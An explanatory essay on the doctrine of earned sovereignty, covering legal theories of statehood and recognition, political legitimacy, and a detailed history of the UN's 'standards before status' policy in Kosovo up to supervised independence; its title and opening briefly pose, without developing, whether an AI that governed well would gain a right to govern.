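# Earned sovereignty and "standards before status": can good government win recognition, for a territory or for an AI?

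## What recognition is, and what it could mean to earn it

Earned sovereignty is a doctrine in international law and diplomacy about how territories should become states. A territory gains the powers of a state in stages, often on conditions, and finally wins acceptance from other states by showing that it governs well, protects its minorities and keeps the peace. The United Nations tried a version of this in Kosovo from 2002. Under the slogan "standards before status", Kosovo's institutions had to meet set standards of government before talks could begin on whether the territory would become independent. A related question is whether an AI system that governed people well would thereby acquire any right to govern them.

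In the territorial case, the goal is recognition, by which a state formally accepts another entity as a state, or a body as a state's government. Very little of the extensive law on recognition concerns the quality of government.

### The legal tests of statehood

Lawyers usually start from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, a treaty that the American states signed in Uruguay in 1933. Article 1 lists four qualifications for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by 2016, but its list has become the standard far beyond those countries.

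A tyranny can meet all four criteria. None of them concerns elections, courts or the treatment of minorities, and the third requires only that a government exist. Article 3 adds that a state's political existence is "independent of recognition by the other states", and Article 6 says that recognition is "unconditional and irrevocable". Read literally, these articles rule out earned sovereignty, because a state does not need recognition to exist, and other states may not attach conditions to recognition or withdraw it.

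Practice is looser than that. Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, a chapter of a standard textbook, observes that governments may make recognition conditional on a regime's democratic character or on undertakings about minorities. He points to the guidelines the European Community adopted when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. In his account, such bargains concern the optional part of relations between states, such as embassies and bilateral treaties. Whether the entity is a state is a separate question of law.

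### Does recognition make a state?

Not everyone accepts that separation. Under the declaratory theory, an entity that meets the criteria is already a state, and recognition merely acknowledges the fact. Under the constitutive theory, recognition gives the entity its legal existence. The Badinter Committee, a panel of five heads of European constitutional courts that advised the European Community on Yugoslavia, took the declaratory side in November 1991. In its first opinion, reprinted in Pellet (1992), *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, it described the effects of recognition as "purely declaratory".

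Crawford leans the same way, largely because the constitutive theory raises questions that its defenders struggle to answer. How many states must recognise a new state? Is it a state only for those that do? May a neighbour annex a territory simply because it does not recognise the government there? States do not act as if non-recognition gave them that right. Arab governments that deny Israel recognition have long held it to account under humanitarian law, as they would a state.

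The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht defended a subtler constitutive theory. He argued that somebody has to judge whether a new entity qualifies as a state, and that without an impartial international body, existing states must do so as a legal duty, not as arbitrary policy. On his view, other states could owe a territory recognition, which is the closest the classical law comes to the idea of earning it. But the territory would earn it by meeting the criteria for statehood, which did not include good government. Crawford doubts that states have this duty. In his view, they must respect certain basic rules in dealing with an entity that meets the criteria, but no rule obliges them to announce recognition or send an ambassador.

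Robert Kolb and Pavle Kilibarda, international lawyers at the University of Geneva, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Statehood in Conflict Classification* (2026) that neither theory holds in every case. They think recognition carries real legal weight when an entity is outside the United Nations and similar bodies, has no acknowledged right to independence such as colonies had, and claims its territory by seceding from a state that objects. Their examples are Kosovo, which only some states recognise, and Somaliland, which claims independence from Somalia and which no UN member recognised until Israel did in December 2025. Political scientists use the term "de facto state" for an entity like Somaliland that governs a territory and a population with little or no recognition.

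The two accounts also differ on whether the International Court of Justice has endorsed the declaratory theory. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Yugoslavia objected that it and Bosnia had not recognised each other at the time of the events. The Court replied that they had since done so, and that any defect was procedural. Crawford takes this as tacit support for the theory, whereas Kolb and Kilibarda maintain that the Court has never confirmed it. The Court seems to have avoided the question more than answered it, which favours their reading. If they are right, recognition matters most in contested secessions, such as that of Kosovo, where the United Nations set its standards.

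### Governments, and a seat at the United Nations

Recognising a government is different from recognising a state. The state is the legal person and the government only represents it, so a coup can replace the government without changing the state. The legal test for a government is whether it controls the country. In 1923 William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, arbitrated a British claim based on concessions from the Tinoco regime, a revolutionary government in Costa Rica that Britain itself had refused to recognise. Taft reasoned that a refusal is good evidence that a regime is not the government when it reflects doubt about the regime's control, but weak evidence when it reflects distaste for the regime's "illegitimacy or irregularity of origin". He found that the Tinoco regime had controlled the country and had therefore been its government.

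Recognition can still decide a great deal that control of territory does not. After Italy conquered Ethiopia, the Emperor Haile Selassie sued in England for assets held there. Britain then accepted Italy as ruler in fact but the Emperor as sovereign in law, and he won the first ruling. Before the appeal, Britain accepted Italy as sovereign in law too, so the Court of Appeal held that the Emperor's rights had passed to the King of Italy. Today, unrecognised authorities generally cannot sue in British or American courts or claim immunity there, though judges usually respect the marriages, divorces and leases of the people who live under them.

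Membership of the United Nations is a further step, which the organisation does not treat as recognition. The UN states in its public guide to membership that it has no authority to recognise a state or a government, and that only other states and governments can do so. An applicant writes to the Secretary-General and accepts the obligations of the UN Charter. The Security Council must then recommend admission by at least nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block the application by voting against it. If the Council recommends admission, the General Assembly can admit the new member by a two-thirds majority.

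The UN Charter does contain a kind of conduct test. According to the United Nations' *How a State Becomes a UN Member*, an applicant must be "peace-loving" and, in the organisation's judgment, "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. But the existing members apply that test, and any one permanent member of the Security Council can block an application. Wide recognition does not guarantee a seat. By May 2026 about four-fifths of UN members recognised Palestine, but it was still not a member. Governments also acknowledge that recognition is political. Parallel Parliament's *Palestinians* (2025) records a written answer in which Baroness Chapman, a British Foreign Office minister, called the recognition of Palestine "a political decision that is compliant with international law".

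### Peoples and borders

Kosovo and Somaliland are hard cases because two principles of international law conflict in both. Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status. Territorial integrity is the right of a state to keep its territory whole, and it protects the parent state, meaning the recognised state from which a territory seeks to separate.

Pellet points out that the UN Charter gives self-determination to all "peoples" without defining the word, and when he wrote, only colonial peoples had invoked it successfully. In *Negotiating the final status of Kosovo*, Weller (2008) argues that governments wrote the definition and made sure nobody could use it against them. Weller had advised Kosovo's delegation and was not neutral, but the record he cites is hard to dispute. Nigeria crushed Biafra's secession while other states stood by, a UN force helped defeat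 Katanga's attempt to leave the Congo, and Russia retook Chechnya by force. His one exception before the 1990s is Bangladesh, which left Pakistan after an Indian invasion.

European governments argued that Yugoslavia was not another exception, because the federation had dissolved and so nobody had seceded from it. The Badinter Committee added that self-determination must not change the frontiers existing at independence unless the states concerned agree. Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia could therefore claim minority rights but no state of their own. Kosovo had been a province of Serbia, not a republic of the federation, and the member states of the European Community ignored its application for recognition.

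Some lawyers and philosophers also defend remedial secession, the claim that a people gains a right to secede when its state gravely abuses it, because the abuser forfeits its title to the territory. Bangladesh is the closest case. But Weller attributes the weak international protest partly to India's standing among non-aligned countries, so the weakness of the protest is thin evidence that states had accepted such a right.

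Remedial secession depends on what the parent state did, while earned sovereignty depends on how the territory's own leaders govern. A people that suffered terribly under the parent state and then came under bad leaders of its own would therefore have a remedial case for independence, but under earned sovereignty it should wait.

### What gives anyone a right to rule

A territory might govern so well that refusing to recognize it seems unfair, whatever the law provides. That thought rests on an idea of legitimacy, which can mean either that people accept a ruler or that the ruler has a moral right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber used the first meaning when he traced legitimacy to faith in tradition, in a leader's charisma or in the legality of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates the two meanings with the notion of de facto authority,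 where a body may claim the right to command, and people may go along with it, although it has no such right.

Philosophers ground the moral right to rule in different things. Performance legitimacy is a claim to rule based on good results for the governed, while authorisation is a claim based on their consent or decision. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, drew a closely related distinction from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government "by the people" supplies what Scharpf calls input legitimacy, because binding decisions come from the preferences of the governed, who then obey rules they made themselves. Government "for the people" supplies output legitimacy, because decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation could not. Scharpf offers both as reasons for a moral duty to obey. Besides good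 results, his output standard requires safeguards against abuse, such as independent courts and officials who answer to voters.

Joseph Raz makes the best-known philosophical case for the performance side. He argues that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by judging for themselves. John Simmons replies that this sort of argument can show only that a state is worth having. In his view, a state has the right to command a particular person only if that person has actually consented. (A neighbour who would manage a family's savings better than the family does has not acquired a right to manage them.) Both views have difficulties. Almost no state began in consent, as David Hume objected long ago, and an appeal to good results does little to persuade the people who lose by them.

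*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) treats the input and output pair as a description of beliefs, and reports a laboratory experiment on what people care about. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charity. They could pay for a say in which charity received it. The more influence they could buy, the more they paid, and those with more influence also complied better with the tax. But most expected other participants to favour charities that they also liked, and Engel concludes that they wanted the say mainly as a means to the result. One experiment with mostly student participants is not enough to establish what citizens want from a state, and it cannot show whether results give anyone a right to rule.

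Secession poses a particular problem for authorisation. Majority rule presupposes a group that accepts being governed together, and Scharpf makes this shared identity a precondition of both kinds of democratic legitimacy. The two sides in a secession disagree about whether the relevant people is the territory's population or the whole parent state's, and a vote cannot settle this because they would first have to agree on who can vote.

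Control, legitimacy and recognition can each occur alone. Suppose a dictator loses an election, jails the winner and is then driven abroad by a coup. The officers who now hold the capital have effective control, though nobody elected them and no state recognises them. The exiled dictator still has recognition, and his ambassador still sits at the United Nations because the General Assembly has not yet rejected his credentials. The election winner, still in jail, has only legitimacy, the right to rule.

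### Three positions on earned sovereignty

The philosopher Allen Buchanan would tie the three together. He argues that states should accept a new political entity as legitimate only if it protects basic human rights, including a minimum of democracy, was not created by usurpation, and treats outsiders justly. Few states have ever bound themselves to such a test, and people disagree about whether they should.

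Supporters of earned sovereignty argue that a territory should gain powers and recognition once it has shown that it can govern well, because the prospect of statehood gives its leaders a reason to do so. Others regard statehood as a right, and argue that a people entitled to independence should not have to meet standards that existing states never had to meet. Sceptics argue that good government gives a territory no claim on other states, which may refuse recognition to respect the parent state's borders or to protect their own interests.

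This dispute is partly moral, and evidence will not settle that part. But the parties also disagree about two factual questions. The first is whether states do reward good government with recognition. The second is whether conditions change how a territory's leaders govern, and whether that change lasts after they receive the reward.

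## How the standards policy worked in Kosovo, and how it ended

Under "standards before status", the United Nations published regular reports on Kosovo's progress. When the Security Council opened talks on status in late 2005, Kosovo had not fully met any of the eight standards.

### A UN administration with no stated end

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 to stop Serbian forces from persecuting Kosovo's Albanian majority. After those forces agreed to leave, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 on 10 June. The resolution put Kosovo under the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK), with a NATO-led force, KFOR, to keep order. Some 220,000 Serbs then fled revenge attacks, according to a news report that Global Policy Forum reprinted.

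Governments on the Council disagreed about Kosovo's final status, and they adopted a text that each side could accept. Its preamble reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, while its operative paragraphs promised Kosovo "substantial autonomy and self-government" until a final settlement. Paragraph 11(e) made UNMIK responsible for facilitating a political process to determine the territory's future status. The resolution set no date for that process and no conditions for starting it.

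At first UNMIK held all legislative and executive power. In 2001 it provided for an elected assembly and a government, known together as the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government, and put them in charge of matters such as health and education. UNMIK kept control of the police, the courts and foreign relations. Its head, the Special Representative of the Secretary-General, could also cancel the assembly's decisions.

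### From a slogan to 109 goals

Michael Steiner, a German diplomat, took over UNMIK in February 2002. In April he gave the Security Council a list of benchmarks that Kosovo's institutions would have to reach before the UN would discuss status. In *Address to the Security Council by Michael Steiner*, a speech from later that year, he explained that he used the benchmarks to measure progress, to decide which powers to hand over, and to judge when the status process could begin. He also told the Council that Kosovo would not be partitioned, divided into ethnic cantons or returned to its position before 1999, but he did not rule out independence.

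The list had eight fields, which UNMIK's *Standards* names as follows:

- functioning democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- sustainable returns (of refugees and displaced people) and the rights of communities, the UN's term for ethnic groups
- the economy
- property rights, including the protection of cultural heritage such as Orthodox monasteries
- dialogue with Belgrade, the Serbian capital
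- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civilian emergency service that had absorbed many former guerrillas of the Kosovo Liberation Army.

For a year and a half, the benchmarks had no timetable. On 5 November 2003 the United Nations launched a mechanism to review progress, and Western governments announced that they would judge in mid-2005 whether Kosovo had done enough for talks to begin. On 10 December Steiner's successor, the former Finnish prime minister Harri Holkeri, published *Standards for Kosovo* with Kosovo's prime minister, Bajram Rexhepi. The document divided the eight fields into 109 goals. In his launch speech, available on ReliefWeb, Holkeri admitted that the document had no introduction because the parties could not agree on the wording, and he regretted that Kosovo Serb representatives had stayed away.

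Officially, Kosovo had to achieve all eight standards before its status could be discussed, as a United Nations official told the Security Council that December. There was no deadline, and the mid-2005 date would not start the process automatically. If Kosovo fell short, its institutions would get more time and another review. But people working on the programme did not expect Kosovo to meet every standard in full. In a planning document written after the spring of 2004, UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, treated it as accepted that full implementation was unrealistic. It expected that Kosovo would have to show progress in a few priority areas.

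UNMIK then turned the goals into the Kosovo Standards Implementation Plan, which it drafted mainly on its own while consulting the Provisional Institutions. On 3 March 2004, Kosovo Serb leaders and the Serbian government refused to take part because they saw the plan as a road map to independence. Two weeks later, before UNMIK could publish the plan, Kosovo had its worst violence since 1999.

### The riots of March 2004

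On 15 March someone shot a young Serb in Caglavica, a village outside the capital, Pristina, and local Serbs blocked the main road in protest. The next day at least two Albanian children drowned in the River Ibar. Kosovo's government assumed, on unconfirmed information, that Serbs had caused the drowning. Tempers were already high because about 18,000 Albanians had demonstrated that day against the arrest of former guerrillas. From 17 March crowds throughout Kosovo attacked Serbs and two smaller minorities, the Roma and Ashkali. The United Nations (2004) concluded that the protests began with little planning, but that organised groups who wanted to drive out the remaining Serbs quickly took them over.

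The same UN report, dated 30 April, puts the official death toll at 19, of whom 11 were Albanians and eight were Serbs. Another 954 people were injured, as were 184 police officers and KFOR personnel. The rioters damaged or destroyed about 730 houses and 36 Orthodox churches, monasteries and other religious or cultural sites. An early press report, RFE/RL (2004), had counted 28 dead two weeks after the riots. The return of displaced people was one of the eight standards, and 4,100 members of minorities fled their homes in less than 48 hours, more than the 3,664 who had come back in all of 2003.

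Kosovo's leaders responded unevenly. On 17 March Rexhepi called for an end to the violence, and the next day he and other ministers went to Caglavica and persuaded the crowd to lift its siege. Other politicians blamed UNMIK or the "parallel structures", the offices, schools and courts that Belgrade still ran for Serbs inside Kosovo. The assembly condemned the violence but spent much of its meeting on 18 March criticising UNMIK and calling for independence. The UN suspected some municipal officials of encouraging the attacks.

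The prospect of status talks had existed for nearly two years, but it had not given most of these politicians enough reason to defend minorities quickly. It did seem to influence them afterwards. The UN observed that foreign condemnation had a "sobering effect" on Albanian leaders, whose statements became firmer, and the government set aside money to rebuild.

UNMIK revised its plan in light of the riots and published it on 31 March. The plan ran to 120 pages, according to IWPR's *Kosovo* (2005). New priority actions required the government to rebuild what the rioters had destroyed, to discipline officials who had failed to respond properly, and to condemn hate speech. The plan set a deadline of the end of 2004 for rebuilding all destroyed property, but the work was still unfinished more than a year after the riots.

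### Why Eide said the policy lacked credibility

The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, asked the Norwegian ambassador Kai Eide to find out what had gone wrong. Eide's brief covered the politics of Kosovo and Belgrade and the conduct of every organisation involved, including the UN. He and a small team questioned party leaders, officials, clergy and students in both places, and consulted diplomats in Vienna, Brussels and New York. He finished his report on 15 July 2004. Annan sent it to the Security Council with his own recommendations in *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2004).

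Eide thought the Albanian majority were angry mainly because unemployment stood at 60 to 70 per cent and nobody could tell them what kind of country they were going to live in, rather than because of ethnic hatred. "You gave us freedom, but not a future," a student told him. He also thought the Serbs were right to believe they were the victims of a campaign to reduce them to a scattered rural population. The international organisations had understood neither group's mood, and the riots surprised them.

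Eide concluded that the "standards before status" policy "lacks credibility". The plan was so detailed and ambitious that neither Albanians nor Serbs believed Kosovo could carry it out in the short term. They therefore doubted that the UN was sincere in offering talks as the reward. Eide agreed that the policy had partly been a way to fill time until foreign governments were ready to address Kosovo's status, and he found that international officials repeated the slogan "with little conviction".

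Eide had a further objection, which applies to any policy that requires a territory to build good institutions before its status is settled. He argued that good institutions also depend on settled status. Institutions work well when local people feel that they own them, and people cannot feel that they own a government without knowing what it is meant to govern.

He also thought that delay would weaken the UN's position. KFOR was shrinking, the economy was getting worse, and Albanian frustration was growing. With each year of waiting, foreign governments would have less power to enforce their conditions and more reason to fear unrest. He wrote that there would be no ideal moment to raise the question of status, and perhaps not even a good one, but that raising it soon was the better choice and probably inevitable.

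Eide wanted to keep the standards but stop requiring Kosovo to meet all of them before status talks could begin. He proposed a few priorities that Kosovo could visibly achieve within months: security, rebuilding, the return of those who had fled, and more local self-government for Serb areas. The full set of standards would remain a long-term programme, continuing after the status talks as part of Kosovo's approach to the European Union. There would be three interim reviews before mid-2005.

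Eide recommended that UNMIK meanwhile hand over more powers and punish their misuse more readily, by overruling decisions, withholding money or removing officials. He noted that successive heads of UNMIK had used such measures far less than their counterparts in Bosnia, and that both Serb and Albanian leaders had remarked on their caution. He evidently supported conditions as long as they were small and enforced.

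The riots probably hastened the end of a policy that was already in trouble. Governments had fixed the mid-2005 review before the riots, and UNHCR's planning shows that at least one UN agency did not expect Kosovo to meet all the standards. Eide insisted that a new strategy would not reward violence, but an Albanian nationalist might understandably have concluded that it did. Two years of benchmarks had brought only a date for a review, and four months after the riots a UN envoy was recommending early talks.

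Annan accepted most of the advice but was more cautious. He maintained that all eight standards still counted and that Kosovo must make "substantial progress" on them before it could move forward. UNMIK would write a technical assessment every quarter and discuss it with Kosovo's institutions and local representatives of the Contact Group, the six governments that steered policy on Kosovo (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Russia). Annan would then add a political judgment in his reports to the Security Council, which would decide whether to open the status process.

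### Measuring a standard

The standard on freedom of movement, for example, required that everyone in Kosovo be able to travel, work and live "without threat or fear of attack, harassment or intimidation", and to use their own language anywhere. *Freedom of Movement*, a text of the standard from after the riots, adds priority actions for the authorities. They had to design an outreach programme for Serbs and other minorities, put up place names in minority languages on request, and provide enough interpreters and translators for minorities to deal with public bodies.

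UNMIK then looked for evidence that life had changed. In mid-April 2005 international police officers questioned 185 members of minorities, most of them Serbs. The United Nations (2005) reported that 92 per cent of them travelled outside their home areas. Of those who did, 83 per cent used ordinary private or public transport, and the rest relied on escorts or UN vehicles. When asked, 64 per cent said they could travel safely in Kosovo, up from 41 per cent in March. Five said they had been victims of crime while travelling in the previous six months, and only one of them had told the police.

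The officers repeated the exercise in November with 583 people. This time 69 per cent felt able to travel safely, and the United Nations (2006) reported that minorities were travelling more freely. But the share who travelled outside their home areas was 83 per cent, lower than in April, perhaps because the two groups differed. Samples of this size can reveal a broad improvement since the riots, but not slight changes from one quarter to the next. People may also give a police officer a more reassuring answer than they would give a neighbour.

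Much of the other evidence concerned what officials had done. By April 2005 the authorities had replaced more than 500 road signs in the southern municipalities with signs in all official languages. In two places people promptly painted over the Serbian names.

The gap between official activity and results was widest for the return of displaced people. The standard required that all displaced people who wished to go home could do so "in safety and dignity". According to the *Municipal Returns Strategy Policy Paper*, each municipality had to write a returns strategy every year. By the spring of 2005, nineteen municipalities had approved theirs and twenty-six had a returns office. Kacanik rejected its strategy on the grounds that the local Serbs had committed crimes before they left. The government had budgeted €10.5 million for the year, and UNHCR recorded 139 returns by members of minorities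 in the first three months.

Steiner had warned in 2002 against judging returns by numbers alone. He thought the test was whether displaced people had a genuine option to go home, with security, housing and work, and that the decision was theirs. This test is fair to a family that would rather stay where it is, and to a government that has made return possible. But it gives an assessor no figure at which the standard is met, so two honest assessors could look at the same 139 people and disagree about whether it had been.

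Kosovo's leaders also could not meet several standards on their own. They needed Belgrade to take part in dialogue, and Serbs to take jobs and seats that Belgrade often told them to refuse. When UNMIK sought more Serb judges and prosecutors, only 4 of 200 applicants were Serbs, partly because applicants stood to lose pension rights in Serbia. In December 2005 the head of Belgrade's coordination centre for Kosovo wrote to Serb employees that they must choose between their jobs in Serbian-run institutions and any work for UNMIK's. A parent state that opposed independence could therefore worsen the territory's record on the standards. Kosovo's own leaders also worsened it, for example by refusing to map out trial municipalities with overwhelming Serb majorities.

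Some of the conduct that the UN praised required sacrifice. In March 2005 the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia indicted Kosovo's prime minister, Ramush Haradinaj, a former guerrilla commander. He resigned at once, surrendered within a day and asked people to stay calm, and they mostly did. Thousands had protested a year earlier when much less prominent men were arrested.

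### What was unmet when the talks began

In May 2005 Annan told the Security Council that none of the eight standards had been "entirely fulfilled". He also said Kosovo's leaders should not see the standards as simply a test to pass on the way to the next stage, although "standards before status" made meeting them a condition for reaching it. In the same report he called for the comprehensive review to begin that summer and to consider "actual political realities" as well as the formal preconditions.

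UNMIK's assessments from April and December 2005 give the position on each standard just before and just after the talks opened.

| Standard | Shortfall in April 2005 | Position at the end of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic institutions | Minorities held 10.2% of central government posts, against a target of 16.6%; the main Serb party boycotted the assembly | 10.7% of posts; boycott continued; seven serious breaches of rules by municipal authorities |
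| Rule of law | Riot prosecutions unfinished; Serbs made up 5.2% of judges and 2.3% of prosecutors | Intimidation of justice staff had increased; no significant progress on corruption |
| Freedom of movement | 64% of minority respondents felt able to travel safely | 69% did, but serious security incidents had increased |
| Returns and community rights | 139 minority returns in three months; over 1,600 people still displaced by the riots | Returns still very low; among the areas of least progress |
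| Economy | 8 of 18 required laws and regulations in place; no anti-corruption agency | Budget adopted on time and privatisation moving fast, but delays elsewhere |
| Property rights | About 4% of the properties on which the UN housing directorate had ruled were back with their owners | Progress, with no general delay or setback |
| Dialogue with Belgrade | Direct talks had only just resumed after more than a year | Small signs of political progress; technical talks stagnated |
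| Kosovo Protection Corps | Minorities were 161 of 3,022 active members | Progress, including more minority recruits |

Between May and December 2005, the UN found delays or setbacks in six of the eight standards, all except property rights and the Protection Corps. Annan was "seriously concerned". None of the eight had been fulfilled when the status talks opened.

Eide carried out the comprehensive review between June and September, and Annan sent it to the Security Council on 7 October 2005. He found that Kosovo had made real progress in building institutions and passing laws, but that it enforced those laws poorly. The police and courts were fragile, and organised crime and corruption threatened stability. Eide called the outlook for a multi-ethnic society "grim", and the return of displaced people had almost stopped.

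He nevertheless advised the Council to open the status process. Drawing on his report of the year before, he argued that no good moment was coming, that everyone in the region now expected talks, and that disappointing them would bring back the stagnation that had preceded the riots. He wanted governments to press harder on the standards during the talks, when Kosovo's leaders would most need foreign goodwill. The Council agreed on 24 October 2005, and in November it endorsed the appointment of Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, as envoy to lead the process.

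In 2007 UNMIK judged its own programme more favourably, claiming that Kosovo had made progress on all 109 goals, and substantial progress on many, though it regretted never having won the active participation of Kosovo's Serbs. UNMIK had an obvious interest in reporting success, but it had been frank about failures in its quarterly reports, and the claim is compatible with them. Kosovo improved in many respects without reaching the level the policy required.

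The standards also remained in use after the policy changed. The European Union included them in its European Partnership, a list of reforms for Kosovo's long-term path towards the EU, and in November 2006 a plan drafted by Kosovo's authorities replaced UNMIK's plan. UNMIK continued to attach conditions to smaller rewards. When it created ministries of justice and internal affairs in December 2005, it withheld operational control of the police and prisons until the new ministries had passed a review of their first three months. This was earned sovereignty on a small scale, applied to one power and with an early date for the decision.

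### The outcome takes shape

The Contact Group limited the possible outcomes before the two sides met. In the spring of 2005 it ruled out partition, union with another country, and a return to the situation before March 1999. Its guiding principles of November 2005 repeated these limits and added that an international civilian and military presence would have to stay for some time to supervise the settlement and protect minorities. They also provided that neither side could block the process once it had begun.

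In January 2006 the Group's ministers went further, publicly reminding Belgrade that any settlement had to be acceptable to the people of Kosovo, most of whom would accept only independence. The Group also told Belgrade privately that the abolition of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, and the events that followed, had made a return to Serbian rule unworkable. The first direct talks in Vienna did not take place until 20 February.

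The reasons in that message concerned what Serbia had done and what Kosovo's people would tolerate, and had little to do with how well Kosovo had met the eight standards. They are much closer to remedial secession than to earned sovereignty. The standards could still affect the pace of the talks and the terms of a settlement, and in June 2006 the Contact Group picked out thirteen priorities for Kosovo to act on. But after January, Kosovo's leaders had good reason to believe independence was coming whether or not they met the standards.

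The two delegations in Vienna discussed local government, religious sites, minority rights and the economy, and remained far apart on most of these issues. They never came close to agreeing on status. Serbia offered wide autonomy, and Kosovo's delegation insisted on independence.

Ahtisaari gave both sides a draft settlement in February 2007 and sent the final version to the Security Council on 26 March. In an accompanying report, he concluded that "the only viable option for Kosovo is independence", under international supervision at first. He thought Serbia could not rule Kosovo again without violent opposition after the repression of the 1990s and eight years of separate government. He also thought the UN administration could not continue indefinitely, because uncertainty about Kosovo's status kept out investors and lenders and held back its democratic development.

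Ahtisaari then argued that Kosovo's institutions were still too weak to protect minorities and build a democracy unaided. Under "standards before status", that finding would have been a reason to delay talks on independence, but he used it to argue for granting independence under supervision.

### Conditions after independence

Under the Ahtisaari plan, Kosovo would receive most of the powers of a state at once. It could write a constitution, sign treaties and apply to join international organisations, but it could not unite with another state or claim a neighbour's territory. The plan made many of the old standards permanent legal duties. Where UNMIK had set targets for minority participation, the plan guaranteed minorities 20 of the assembly's 120 seats, ten of them for Serbs, and gave minority members a collective veto over certain laws affecting their vital interests. Serbs would have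 several new or enlarged municipalities, with extra powers over schools and health care and the right to receive money from Belgrade. Protective zones would surround more than forty religious and cultural sites. Kosovo would dissolve the Protection Corps and could form a lightly armed security force of no more than 2,500 active members.

An International Civilian Representative would supervise all this, and could annul laws and decisions that broke the settlement and remove officials who obstructed it. An EU mission would support the police and courts, with power to handle serious crimes itself, and NATO troops would remain. The representative would answer to a steering group of governments and international organisations, which would hold a first review after two years and end the supervision once Kosovo had carried out the settlement.

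Ahtisaari's plan reversed the order of the earlier policy, under which UNMIK had held back talks on status until Kosovo met the standards. The plan would settle status first and hold back only full control. This removed the uncertainty that Eide had blamed for much of the trouble, and it narrowed the supervisor's task to judging whether Kosovo had carried out a particular set of legal obligations. But it also granted the largest incentive, independence, at the start. A supervisor could hardly take that back, though they could still overrule a minister or dismiss an official.

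The Security Council never approved the plan. Russia, which could veto it, insisted that Serbia must agree to any settlement, and in July 2007 Western governments gave up on a draft resolution. Envoys from the European Union, the United States and Russia then led four more months of negotiations, which ended in December without agreement.

On 17 February 2008 Kosovo's assembly declared independence while its Serb members stayed away. In the declaration it accepted the obligations in Ahtisaari's plan and invited the international supervision the plan described. Ahtisaari had wanted the Security Council to approve supervised independence. Without that approval, it depended on Kosovo's own promise and on the governments that chose to recognise it. The governments that backed the plan formed the steering group and appointed a Dutch diplomat, Pieter Feith, as International Civilian Representative.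 Kosovo's new constitution came into force that June.

In July 2012 the steering group decided that Kosovo had substantially carried out the settlement, and on 10 September it ended supervision and closed Feith's office. The EU mission and the NATO force stayed. UNMIK also stayed, with a much smaller role, because the Security Council has never replaced Resolution 1244.

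## The case for making sovereignty something to be earned

Ahtisaari's plan, which would have given Kosovo independence first and supervised it afterwards, was as much a form of earned sovereignty as the "standards before status" policy it replaced, because the doctrine allowed for both. Paul Williams and Michael Scharf, both law professors, and James Hooper, a former American diplomat, developed the doctrine through the Public International Law & Policy Group, which gives free legal help to states and separatist territories in peace talks. The group proposed an early version for Kosovo in 1998, and the three men set out the general idea five years later.

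In *Resolving Sovereignty-Based Conflicts*, Williams, Scharf and Hooper (2003) described earned sovereignty as the managed transfer of powers from a state to a territory inside it. The territory may gain enough powers to seek recognition, or it may settle for stable autonomy. They presented this as a technique negotiators were already using. They did not claim that it had become a rule of customary law or that it would suit every conflict.

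Williams and Jannotti Pecci (2004) thought the usual approaches to conflicts over self-determination were failing. *Earned Sovereignty* cites a count of 75 such conflicts between 1956 and 2002. Twelve had ended by agreement and twelve by military victory, while 22 were still going on and 29 were merely contained, usually by peacekeepers. In their view, part of the trouble was that parent states used the legal principle of sovereignty to justify holding a territory by force, while separatists used the principle of self-determination to justify taking it. Earned sovereignty gives each side something while the final decision is postponed.

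### Six elements, three of them optional

Every version of the doctrine has three core elements. The first is a period of shared sovereignty, when the territory exercises some powers and the parent state or an international body exercises the rest. The second is institution building, when the territory uses that period to create or reform the bodies it needs to govern itself, usually with foreign help. The third is the determination of final status, when a referendum or a negotiation settles whether the territory becomes independent or stays in the parent state with more autonomy. Williams and Jannotti Pecci add that this last step always depends on the consent of other states. Even a territory that completes the process is therefore not guaranteed recognition.

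Negotiators can add any of three optional elements. Under phased sovereignty, the territory receives its powers gradually over a set period. Under conditional sovereignty, it must meet certain benchmarks, such as protecting minorities or disarming its fighters, before a transfer of powers or the decision on its final status. An outside body usually judges, with some discretion, whether it has met them. Constrained sovereignty limits the new state after independence, for example by keeping foreign troops there or forbidding it to unite with a neighbour. Ahtisaari's plan relied heavily on this last element.

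Conditions are thus optional, although the word "earned" brings them to mind. Kirschner's *Making Bread from Broken Eggs* compares the core elements to eggs, flour and the finished loaf, and conditions to the yeast. A territory can complete the process without meeting any benchmark, by building institutions and waiting for its referendum date.

"Standards before status" was an unusual version of the doctrine. Earlier proposals for Kosovo had attached conditions to the transfer of powers and to the kind of status Kosovo would receive, whereas Steiner's policy attached them to the opening of talks. Williams and Jannotti Pecci report that many critics objected to this. The alternative was to set a date for the talks and let Kosovo's progress on the standards determine how fast it gained powers and what status it got. Williams and Jannotti Pecci believed that Western governments had in effect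 done this in late 2003, when they announced a review for 2005. That was optimistic, since officially Kosovo still had to meet all eight standards before the talks could begin.

### Sovereignty as a bundle of powers

All of this assumes that sovereignty can be divided. Hooper and Williams (2003), in *Earned Sovereignty*, treat it as a bundle of functions rather than something a territory either has or lacks. These functions include foreign relations, defence, policing, immigration, currency, trade, taxation, natural resources, education and the courts. Because the parties can transfer each function separately, they can agree on who will run the police or collect taxes without first agreeing on who is sovereign.

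East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, is an example. While the United Nations administered it from 1999, UN officials ran ministries including internal security, justice and finance, and Timorese ministers ran infrastructure, economic affairs, social affairs and even foreign affairs. Montenegro had a central bank, a foreign ministry and unofficial embassies while it still shared a state with Serbia, and it used the euro while Serbia used the dinar.

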